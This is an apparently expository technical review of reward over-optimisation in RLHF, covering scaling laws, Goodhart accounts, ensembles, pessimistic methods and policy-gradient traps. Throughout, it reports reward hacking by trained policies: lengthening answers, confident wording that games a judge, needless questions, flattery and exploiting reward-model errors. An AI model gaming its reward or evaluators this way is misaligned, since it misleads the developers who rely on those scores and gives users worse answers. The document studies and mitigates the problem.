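With an illustrative p of 1%, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons support about 9.9 nats and at most 4.5 standard deviations. Ten times as much labelling therefore adds only about 2.3 nats to the budget and raises the maximum gain by 14%.

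Nobody can measure p directly, since it stands for how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. The formula is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one. A developer would find the peak by experiment with one dataset, then adjust the budget slightly when the dataset grows. The formula has a plateau where Gao's laws have a peak, because it describes the best possible use of the comparisons. How far quality falls beyond that point depends on the faults of the actual proxy.

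To test the dependence on M, the researchers used the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. They sampled 600 responses from a Qwen3 model for each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

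With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) fit these peaks with an R² of 0.970 to 0.992. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, R² was 0.992 with √(log M), 0.803 with √M and 0.571 with M. Drawing the labels at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities changed 33.6% of them and lowered R² for √(log M) to between 0.947 and 0.963, still far above the values for √M and M.

These results clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M, but they are weaker evidence about the exact form of the slow growth. A fit linear in log M reached 0.990 for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted that proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and the two curves have almost the same shape over that range. With noiseless labels, however, √(log M) predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies.

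For all four prompts examined, the gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side, unlike the bell curve that the theory assumes. The law still fit, which suggests that it doesn't depend closely on this assumption. The experiment enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it doesn't show whether more comparisons on the same prompts would help as much.

A larger gap is that Aouad and colleagues never trained a policy. Best-of-n and reweighting both choose among the same 8,192 sampled responses, so neither can move more than log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, on a prompt. PPO policies often move much further, partly through changes that don't affect the reward, and produce responses that such a sample would never contain. A budget of log(pM) nats may therefore be too small for PPO, even if the peak moves with the logarithm of M. The researchers name policy training and human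 preferences as the next things to test.

### When the gold standard is itself a model

The laws of Gao and Aouad both describe agreement with a gold model, so they apply to people only to the extent that the gold model judges as people do. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 responses was a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. Its gold reward was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the correct answer, a sponge, so the wrong answer appears as an improvement on the gold curve.

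Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures the mismatch between proxy and labels but not the one between labels and what people actually want. For instance, if labellers reward answers that merely look right, the policy will learn to produce such answers. Reward models may also share errors. This may have happened with Gao's gold model and proxies, which all had the GPT-3 architecture. Gold reward could then keep rising after people would have seen quality decline. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which should reduce the shared errors but not eliminate them.

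Whether over-optimisation appears can depend on the choice of gold standard. *AlpacaFarm* trained versions of LLaMA 7B on the preferences of 16 crowdworkers and had crowdworkers judge the results. It tested PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n responses. As the proxy reward rose, the human win rates rose to a peak and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the judgements, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. Human judges preferred PPO, which won 55.1% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, compared with 50.7% for best-of-1,024.

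GPT-4 had seemed a good substitute for human annotators because it agreed with the majority of three of them 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%), but its labels were much more consistent than people's. A human annotation differed from the majority of three other human annotations in 35% of cases, while the equivalent figure for GPT-4 was only 10%. When the researchers replaced the single prompt with 13 simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the training labels, over-optimisation returned. They suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy can exploit sooner.

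The gold model in Gao's experiments labelled every pair with perfect consistency, so a policy trained on ordinary human labels may peak earlier than the synthetic curves suggest. Neither of the human-rated curves, from 2020 and 2023, comes with a fitted formula, so the human ratings support the rise and fall but not yet the specific laws.

Developers can also check for over-optimisation with human labels they already have. The *RLHF Book* describes a 2022 test in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer produced matching gains in the second's. The test misses any error that both halves of the data contain.

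Fresh human ratings are the more direct check, but they become less reliable when a developer needs them. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with each other on 70.8% of pairs of summaries from a supervised model, but on only about 60% of pairs from the policy trained with human feedback. Agreement between their larger reward model and the labellers also fell, from 69.7% to 62.3%. Small differences in quality take many ratings to detect. With 805 instructions, the human win rates in *AlpacaFarm* had a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a three-point drop from one checkpoint to the next could easily be chance.

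## Why the reward and true quality part, and what delays it

Random errors in the reward slow the growth of true quality, but they cannot by themselves make it fall. Researchers often call such a fall an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Several accounts explain why the law applies to trained policies, each with different assumptions about the errors.

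### Independent noise

Suppose that a response's proxy reward is its true quality V plus an error X. Both follow bell curves, and the error is independent of the quality. Among responses that score u points above average on the proxy, the average true quality is then above its own average by

u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

where σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of quality and error. With equal variances this is u/2, so half of any gain in proxy reward is real.

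If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 16 responses scores on average 2.50 points above the mean on the proxy and 1.25 points above it in quality. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. Taking more than 60 times as many samples adds only about one point of quality. Each additional sample raises expected quality by less than the one before, but never lowers it.

The same is true of KL-penalised training. The optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so quality ends up where it would have been if the policy had trained on true quality with the same β, and lowering β always raises it. The error's only effect is to add KL divergence that doesn't improve quality. With equal variances, a budget of K nats raises quality by σ_V√K,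 whereas a perfect reward would raise it by σ_V√(2K).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version that doesn't require bell curves. It assumes that error and quality are independent, that very large values of either are exponentially rare, and that quality has no upper limit. True quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero. True quality can therefore decline only if errors depend on quality or are sometimes enormous.

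### Errors on unfamiliar responses

A reward model learns mostly from responses that the reference model tends to give, so it may misjudge the ones that model rarely gives. Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.99% of the time and an odd answer 0.01% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the plain answer 0 and the good answer 1. It gives the odd answer 2, although its true quality is −1. The formula for the optimal policy gives these results:

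| β | KL from the reference model | Share of odd answers | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.07 nats | 0.06% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 nats | 4.5% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 4.6 nats | 44% | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 nats | 96% | 1.96 | −0.91 |

Weak selection pressure mostly promotes good answers, because the odd answers that the reward model scores even higher are too rare to matter. As the pressure increases, it promotes the highest-scoring answers, even if they were rare at first. True quality therefore rises and then falls, even though the reward model stays the same.

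Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how a proxy reward model's accuracy changes during training. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model served as the gold standard. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the level of guessing. The share of responses whose advantage had the wrong sign grew, so training promoted more summaries that it should have suppressed.

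How fast can the error grow? Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a ceiling. For any positive number λ,

mean error under the policy ≤ ( KL + log of the reference model's mean of exp(λ × error) ) / λ

Here the error is the absolute difference between proxy reward and true reward. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, so the upper bound rises linearly with KL. If the reference model's errors are sometimes so large that the mean of the exponential doesn't exist, the bound is infinite for every λ.

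### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues analyse that case. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x, as it does under a power law. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000, and such errors average 1,500. A policy that gives these responses 1% of the time raises its mean proxy reward by about 15 points while moving only 0.15 nats from the reference model. A policy that favours responses with errors above a million can make the same gain while moving only 0.0003 nats. If the proxy reward followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, moving 0.15 nats could raise its mean by at most 0.55 points.

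Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, it stays close to its starting level because the policy has barely changed. A KL penalty cannot rule out such policies. The theorem doesn't require the proxy's error to be independent of true quality, but it shows only that these policies exist, and training may never find them.

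Under stronger assumptions, including independence, the result also covers selection by a threshold, where only responses whose proxy reward exceeds some level are kept. As that level rises indefinitely, the average quality of the kept responses returns to the reference model's average. It can rise first, but this account does not predict a fall below the starting point.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested don't appear to behave this way. They used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A search for token sequences with extreme scores raised the reward only from 0.33 to 2.24. Giving the best of these sequences 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and add about 0.02 points to the mean reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule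 out rarer and larger errors.

If the reward error has light tails, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw must come from dependence between the error and true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a policy optimised for high error produces features that people dislike, such as those in the table's odd answer. They leave open why responses with large errors tend to be bad.

### The geometric account

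True quality can decline even without rare responses or unusual errors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives the decline from the limits on what any policy can do. The paper uses how often a policy takes each action in each state as the policy's coordinates. In these coordinates, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and every reward increases steadily in one fixed direction. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, a step straight along the proxy's direction raises both. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward while raising the proxy.

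In a simple example, an answer consists of useful points and filler sentences. The proxy reward is the total number of both, while true quality is the number of useful points minus a fifth of the number of filler sentences. The directions in which the two increase fastest are 56 degrees apart. Training adds useful points and filler at the same rate until the answer contains all 10 available useful points. The proxy reward is then 20 and the quality is 8. After that, only filler can raise the proxy, and 20 more filler sentences raise it to 40 while lowering the quality to 4.

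This geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. If the true reward's direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy's, no step within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction can lower the true reward. In the example, θ is 56, so steps within 34 degrees are safe. Adding only filler is a step at 45 degrees, so the rule stops training exactly at the true reward's peak. But a developer must know an upper limit on θ, and a cautious guess that is too high stops training too soon.

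The account assumes finitely many states and actions, and an optimiser that follows the steepest path through the solid. A language model's updates follow the gradient in its weights, which can take a different path. Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems, with proxies that blended the true reward with an unrelated one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

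### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's expected value while lowering the expected true reward. Very few proxies meet this condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem that, if the available policies include every small variation of some policy, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

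Even if a reward model ranks all responses correctly, raising the mean proxy reward can lower the mean true quality. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. A policy that gives the worst response 60% of the time and the best 40% of the time has a mean proxy reward of 0.8 and a mean quality of 1.2. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle response raises the mean proxy reward to 1 and lowers the mean quality to 1.

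For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists under mild conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition of unhackable is too restrictive, since it rejects almost every reward that anyone would use. The theorem shows that some harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will make it. A weaker guarantee compares only two policies, the reference model and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves such a guarantee for its corrected reward.

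### Features that policies have exploited

Length is the feature with the clearest measurements. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with four standard algorithms, and its responses grew by 31% to 47%. Responses from Llama 3 8B grew by 15% to 21%. REINFORCE++ lengthened Qwen's responses the most. Under it, Qwen's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the answers with those of another system, rose from 15.8% to 26.4%. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 15.5% to 21.4%, so the correction removed more than 40% of the apparent gain. The remaining six points suggest that Qwen also improved in other ways.

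Confident wording has also earned undeserved reward. Reflection first graded Beam's factual answers on five levels, ranking confident correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, refusals, hedged wrong answers and other wrong answers. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection then switched to three levels and told the judge to treat hedged answers as refusals, which earn 0.5. Answering without hedging now raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds one half.

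Beam also began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversations, a habit it picked up from tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for withheld information. Reflection added one grader that penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-praise, and another that penalised holding back, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. It weighted each penalty by how often the grader's flags agreed with human labels. It multiplied the preference reward by both penalties, and the needless questions became less frequent.

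In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest a common cause for such exploits. A single score can't capture everything people value, but it does reflect surface features that often accompany good answers, such as length, formatting and an authoritative tone. Producing these features is easier than improving the answer. Flattery is another such feature, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

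### Ensembles of reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust a score on which they disagree. If three of them scored the odd answer in the table 2, 0 and −2, the mean would be 0 and the minimum −2, so using either as the reward would not promote the answer. Coste and colleagues tested using the lowest score in the ensemble and, separately, subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Both methods reduced over-optimisation in experiments with a gold reward model.

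Ensembles fail when all members make the same mistake. If all three reward models scored the odd answer 2, there would be no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that policies do exploit such shared errors, and concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

Recent comparisons are even less favourable to ensembles. Ono and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of three small reward models, with a penalty for disagreement. Each ensemble's combined size was close to that of the single reward model used for comparison. A gold model compared the policies' responses with human-written ones. On summaries, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy won 6.1% of comparisons after training with the ensemble, 21.0% after training with the single model and 15.7% before either. Using larger models in the ensemble didn't help. The ensemble did better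 on the AlpacaFarm instructions, where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy won 38.3% with the ensemble and 26.9% with the single model. Wang and colleagues measured the highest gold reward each method reached during training. The same kind of ensemble peaked at 1.00, PPO at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27.

### Constraints and pessimism

A developer can also cap how high a reward may go. Moskovitz and colleagues applied such caps to RLHF as explicit constraints. In the filler example, a cap of 20 on the proxy reward would stop training at the peak. When a developer combines several rewards, a cap on each one prevents the policy from reaching a high total by pushing a single reward past the point where it tracks quality. But the developer has to measure true quality to find the caps. Wang and colleagues object that restricting the policy also suppresses real improvements.

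Pessimistic methods keep the reward free to rise but assume that it is partly wrong. Standard robust optimisation judges a policy by its reward under the worst reward function within a total error of δ from the proxy. For one prompt this amounts to maximising

mean proxy reward − δ × (probability of the most frequent response)

The penalty is the same whether the most frequent response ranks first or last, so the method tends to spread probability more than it should. Suppose three responses score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ is 0.5. The best policy under this rule produces each of the top two responses half the time.

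Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the same altered reward function. With the same scores and δ, this rule gives the top response a probability of 70% and the runner-up 30%. They prove that the regret rule achieves true quality at least as high as the standard rule does when the proxy ranks responses correctly.

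In training, the regret rule becomes a bonus added to the rewards within each GRPO group, and δ grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Wang and colleagues tested it on a Qwen2.5 policy with 0.5 billion parameters and averaged the results over five runs. The regret rule peaked at a gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 0.79 for standard robust optimisation. Every method could still lose quality if the policy moved too far from the reference model.

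Ono and colleagues apply pessimism to each response separately. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage. The answer is

Δ = |advantage| / distance

where the distance is between the reward model's internal features for the response and the average features of its group. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Take two responses at a distance of 1, with advantages of 0.5 and 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training then promotes the first less strongly and suppresses the second, because a small error in the reward model could have reversed its sign.

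On summarization, SignCert-PO raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 21.0% to 60.0%. The gain shrank with larger models and with more training data for the reward model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, SignCert-PO did no better than ordinary training, and BSPO, a method that discourages unfamiliar responses, did better than both. SignCert-PO also needs a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues cut the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

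### Updating the reward model

Retraining the reward model can correct its errors, which pessimism leaves in place. In iterated RLHF, which Wolf and colleagues studied in 2025, developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. If the policy has begun to give odd answers, people see them and rank them lower. Each round requires new human labels.

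Huang and colleagues try to update the reward model without new human labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. After each step, it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group and updates a small part of the reward model on these new comparisons. On UltraFeedback, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with a Llama policy. The gain is surprising because the new comparisons come from the reward model's own scores. They cannot reveal an error that the reward model makes consistently, so R2M complements human labels more than it replaces them.

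The gains of the three methods from 2026 depend heavily on the starting point:

| Method and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO or Dr. GRPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignCert-PO, Pythia 1B, summaries | Win rate against human-written summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| SignCert-PO, Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | Same | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Regret rule, Qwen2.5 0.5B, dialogue | Peak gain in gold reward | 0 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
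| R2M, Llama 3 8B, dialogue | Win rate corrected for length | 22.9% | 29.5% | 35.6% |
| R2M, Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Win rate | 42.3% | 75.2% | 81.0% |

The largest gain by far came in the run where ordinary training had failed almost completely. Where ordinary training already worked well, the methods added between one and six points to the win rate. Longer responses don't explain R2M's gain in dialogue, because its responses were about 9% shorter than those from plain GRPO. All these comparisons use models as judges. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model's evaluations to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

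Retraining on fresh outputs can also make a verifier worse. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider answers that must meet two conditions, such as a correct number in the required format. One verifier checks only the format. The developer measures how often it scores a fully successful answer above a failed one, with ties counting half. As the policy learns the format, nearly all the remaining failures are wrong numbers in the right format, which even a perfect format checker scores the same as successes. If q is the share of failures with the right format, a perfect checker's result is 1 − q/2. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, training raised q from 16% to 96%, and the perfect checker's result fell from 0.92 to 0.52.

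A developer who mistakes this drop for a fault may retrain the checker on the policy's latest outputs, which contain almost no format errors. In every comparison on an ECG benchmark, retraining a checker on overall success made it worse at recognising the kind of failure it was meant to detect. Keeping examples of that failure in the training data prevented this. The same probably applies to reward models. Once a policy stops using an exploit, new samples no longer show it, so developers should keep the older comparisons that penalise it.

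### Beam's three recipes

Reflection combined several of these remedies while training Beam for conversation. With the first recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The second recipe used stronger judges and harder comparison responses, and quality no longer collapsed but stopped improving early. In the third recipe, Reflection also fixed the exploits it had found, and quality rose throughout training and ended higher than in any earlier run.

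The measure of quality in these runs was an Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses against other models. A separate judge model compared the responses to 455 open-ended prompts with those of six other models. Reflection repeatedly adjusted both this judge and the reward model used in training to agree with people, so a flaw in the human labels could have affected both.

Fresh human labels were the main defence against over-optimisation. Every two weeks, annotators compared responses from the latest checkpoints with those of other models on 200 to 300 prompts, with five people judging each pair. With that many prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a single batch can show a large drop in quality but not a slow decline. The labels also showed that annotators cared most about coverage of the request when judging early checkpoints, but gave more weight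 to focus as the model improved. A reward model fitted only to the early labels would probably have kept rewarding coverage after people had begun to want shorter, more focused answers.

Better supervised fine-tuning had also raised the starting model's score by about 100 Elo points over successive versions, which may account for part of the final recipe's lead. The better starting point is less likely to explain why one run collapsed and another kept rising. The plateau could mean that selection had come to favor the remaining exploits instead of true quality, but Reflection did not test this.

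The best evidence that the judge still tracked human opinion comes from the final model. The judge's ratings predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

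## How strong updates trap a policy in a local optimum

Large updates can make a policy settle on a response with a mediocre proxy reward and stop improving, even though better-scoring responses exist. This differs from over-optimisation, in which the policy earns a high proxy reward but gives poor answers. Researchers call both failures "collapse", which makes them easy to confuse.

Over-optimisation and getting stuck in a local optimum need different treatment. An over-optimised policy has found high-reward responses, so the developer needs a better reward or less optimisation pressure. Correcting the reward probably wouldn't help a policy stuck on a mediocre response, because the policy hasn't found the responses that already earn a high reward. To check whether a policy is stuck, a developer can compare it with best-of-64 sampling from the reference model. If best-of-64 earns a much higher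 proxy reward, and no KL penalty is holding the policy back, training has missed responses that the reference model could already give.

### A trap with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and that the policy produces them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. If training samples a group of eight, there is a 66% chance that the group does not include the best response. If the group contains four copies of each of the other two, GRPO gives the 0.8 response an advantage of 1 and the worst response an advantage of −1.

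In a softmax policy with one parameter per response, a small update might add 0.1 to the parameter of the 0.8 response and subtract 0.1 from the worst response's parameter. The best response stays at about 5%. If the update is 3 instead of 0.1, the 0.8 response rises to 99.2% and the best one drops to 0.55%. The best response loses probability even though its own parameter hasn't changed, because the three probabilities must add up to 1.

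With updates of 0.1, the policy would need thirty such groups in a row to reach the point that the large update reaches after eight samples. The chance that none of the thirty contains the best response is about 0.2%. Usually the best response would turn up early and receive the largest advantage.

Afterwards, about 94% of groups consist of eight identical 0.8 responses, so all their advantages are zero. The best response appears in about one group in 23. When it appears alongside seven 0.8 responses, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, which may be enough for it to recover. But training may return to a given prompt only a few times. Over ten more groups, the policy has a 36% chance of sampling the best response at least once.

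### Why softmax policies linger near a mediocre choice

The policy would be slow to leave this position even if its gradient were computed exactly instead of estimated from samples. The 0.8 response now scores almost exactly the mean, and the best response is too rare to add much to the gradient. Every part of the gradient is therefore small, which puts the policy on a plateau.

The growth equation gives how long the best response takes to reach 50% when its only competitor is the 0.8 response, assuming exact gradients and a learning rate of 1. The table compares this time with the wait for a first sample.

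| Share of the best response | Time to reach 50% | Average number of groups of 8 until it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62 | 3 |
| 0.55% | 479 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,532 | 125 |
| 0.01% | 25,044 | 1,250 |

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, demonstrated such a plateau with three choices that gave rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% for these choices was close to the optimum after 100 steps. Another that started at 1%, 5% and 94% first moved towards the 0.9 choice and needed more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

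They also derived a condition under which the best of three choices can only gain. It must be at least

(r₂ − r₃) / (2 × (r₁ − r₂))

times as common as the worst choice, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from highest to lowest. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 the ratio is 2. If the middle response scores 0.99 instead of 0.8, the ratio rises to about 50. Until the policy meets the condition, the middle response may grow at the best one's expense, so a nearly optimal alternative can hold a policy back for longer than a clearly inferior one. It also costs less reward while it does so.

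### When the trap is a true local optimum

A policy that almost always gives the 0.8 response is not strictly at a local optimum, because moving a little probability to the best response would raise the reward. Mei and colleagues proved that a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every choice always converges to the best one if its gradients are exact. Their proof uses a particular learning rate, and *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends the result to any constant rate. However, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a proof that convergence takes an enormous number of steps on some problems with many states.

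True local optima can arise when responses share parameters. For example, suppose a policy can adjust only its typical length, on a prompt where short answers score 0.8, medium ones 0 and long ones 1. If it now writes short answers, every small increase in length lowers the reward, so gradient training will never reach the long ones. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives conditions on shared features that rule out convergence to an inferior choice, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

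Training can also get stuck because it never visits some situations. Mei and colleagues constructed a problem with several separate states, some of which training never starts from. The gradient for those states is zero whatever the policy does there, so training never corrects a bad choice in them. For language models, the equivalent would be a kind of prompt that is missing from the training set and doesn't benefit from training on other prompts.

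### Fast commitment and reliable convergence

Real training estimates gradients from sampled responses, so a policy can settle permanently on an inferior one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) explains this through a method's committal rate. This rate measures how fast the combined probability of all other responses shrinks if training happens to sample the 0.8 response at every step.

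If that probability is 1/(t + 1) at step t, the chance of sampling only the 0.8 response for T steps is

(1/2) × (2/3) × … × (T/(T + 1)) = 1/(T + 1)

Suppose a policy keeps sampling the same inferior response, and each update lowers its probability of sampling any other. If that probability is 1/(t + 1) after t updates, the policy is certain to try something else eventually. If it shrinks as 1/(t + 1)², the policy never samples another response in at least half of runs. Mei and colleagues prove that a method can be sure of finding the best choice only if its probability of sampling alternatives to an inferior choice shrinks no faster than about 1/t.

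The plain softmax gradient commits at exactly this rate. Natural policy gradient, which brought a rare behaviour to 50% far sooner in the earlier comparison, commits exponentially fast. This speed is purely an advantage when gradients are exact, but when they are sampled, the policy has a positive chance of ending on any of the available choices, including the worst.

The paper turns this into a general trade-off. A method that uses only the rewards it has sampled, and treats good and bad choices alike, can either be guaranteed to reach the best choice or converge faster than 1/t, but not both. Since PPO builds on the natural gradient, Mei and colleagues think the trade-off explains why PPO's results vary so much between random seeds. They suggest running several copies and keeping the best. If each run fails 30% of the time, four independent runs all fail less than 1% of the time, but four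 full runs are rarely affordable for a large language model.

The theorems assume noiseless rewards. The version of natural gradient that fails subtracts no baseline, so every positive reward strengthens whichever response the policy sampled. With a baseline of 0.9 in the three-response example, sampling the response with reward 0.8 would weaken it, and Mei and colleagues prove that natural gradient then finds the best response. But choosing that baseline requires knowing the top two rewards in advance. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, which is 0.8 once the policy has settled on the 0.8 response. On that prompt, this baseline stops the policy from strengthening the response further but doesn't weaken it.

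### A limit on the size of updates

How large can an update safely be? Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, derive a limit for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives each answer a 1 or a 0. They average ∇ log π over the correct responses, do the same for the wrong ones, and call the difference the gradient gap. An update of length η gains more the better its direction matches this gap. If m measures the match, the change in the log-odds of success is at least

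η × m − (L + 8G²) × η²

The formula assumes that the gradient of a response's log-probability has length at most G and changes by at most L per unit of movement in the parameters. The gain is proportional to the step size η and the possible loss to η², so a step that is too long can lower the log-odds even if it points in the right direction. With m = 0.9 and L = G = 1, a step of 0.05 raises the log-odds by at least 0.0225. At 0.1 the guaranteed gain is zero, and at 0.2 the log-odds could fall by as much as 0.18.

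Suk and Duan prove that training converges to full success if the update keeps matching the gap and the step size η stays below both m / (2(L + 8G²)) and 1/(2√L). They also construct a problem in which every update points in a helpful direction but a constant step above 60m / (L + G²) drives the success rate to zero. Wrong answers are usually more varied than right ones, and in this problem that variety makes a long step overshoot. For L = G = 1, the proven-safe and proven-dangerous step sizes differ by a factor of 540. The results therefore establish how the threshold scales, but not a specific step size that a developer could use.

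This doesn't contradict the result that any constant learning rate works for separate parameters and exact gradients. In that result, the learning rate multiplies a gradient that shrinks near a plateau, whereas Suk and Duan's η is the distance the parameters move.

Their collapse also differs from settling on the 0.8 response, because rewards are either 1 or 0 and no response can score in between. Their account of training that stalls below a 100% success rate is a closer parallel. As the success rate J rises, GRPO's steps shrink in proportion to √(J(1 − J)), but the safe step length shrinks in proportion to 1 − J. A learning rate that is exactly at the limit when J is 50% is three times the limit at 90% and about ten times the limit at 99%. Suk and Duan hypothesize that this is why success rates level off early.

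Their GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems support the predicted link between accumulated progress and accuracy, but they do not test the collapse. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) comes closer to testing it, with a small comparison of learning rates on school maths problems. At the highest rate, 0.00003, accuracy peaked at step 30 and then fell 10 points by step 80. At a tenth of that rate, the run had not converged by step 80. Each setting had only one run, so the comparison shows that a high rate can harm accuracy but does not locate the threshold.

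### Falling entropy

Developers of language models can't list every response and check which ones have become rare, so they track policy entropy. At each token, entropy is the sum of −p log p over the possible next tokens, and developers log the average during training. Entropy is 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 nats when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%.

Under the replicator equation, entropy changes at a rate of

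−Cov(log p, advantage)

Reinforcing a likely token lowers the policy's entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. Most sampled tokens are likely, so successful training tends to lower entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) confirms that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the drop in entropy.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between entropy H and test performance R:

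R = −a × exp(H) + b

"The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models" fits the equation R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is policy entropy, to eleven base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families. The models were trained on maths and code without any measure to keep entropy up. The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Performance can't exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. With illustrative values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a model with 0.5 nats of entropy scores 43.5%, and using up all of that entropy raises its score only to 50%.

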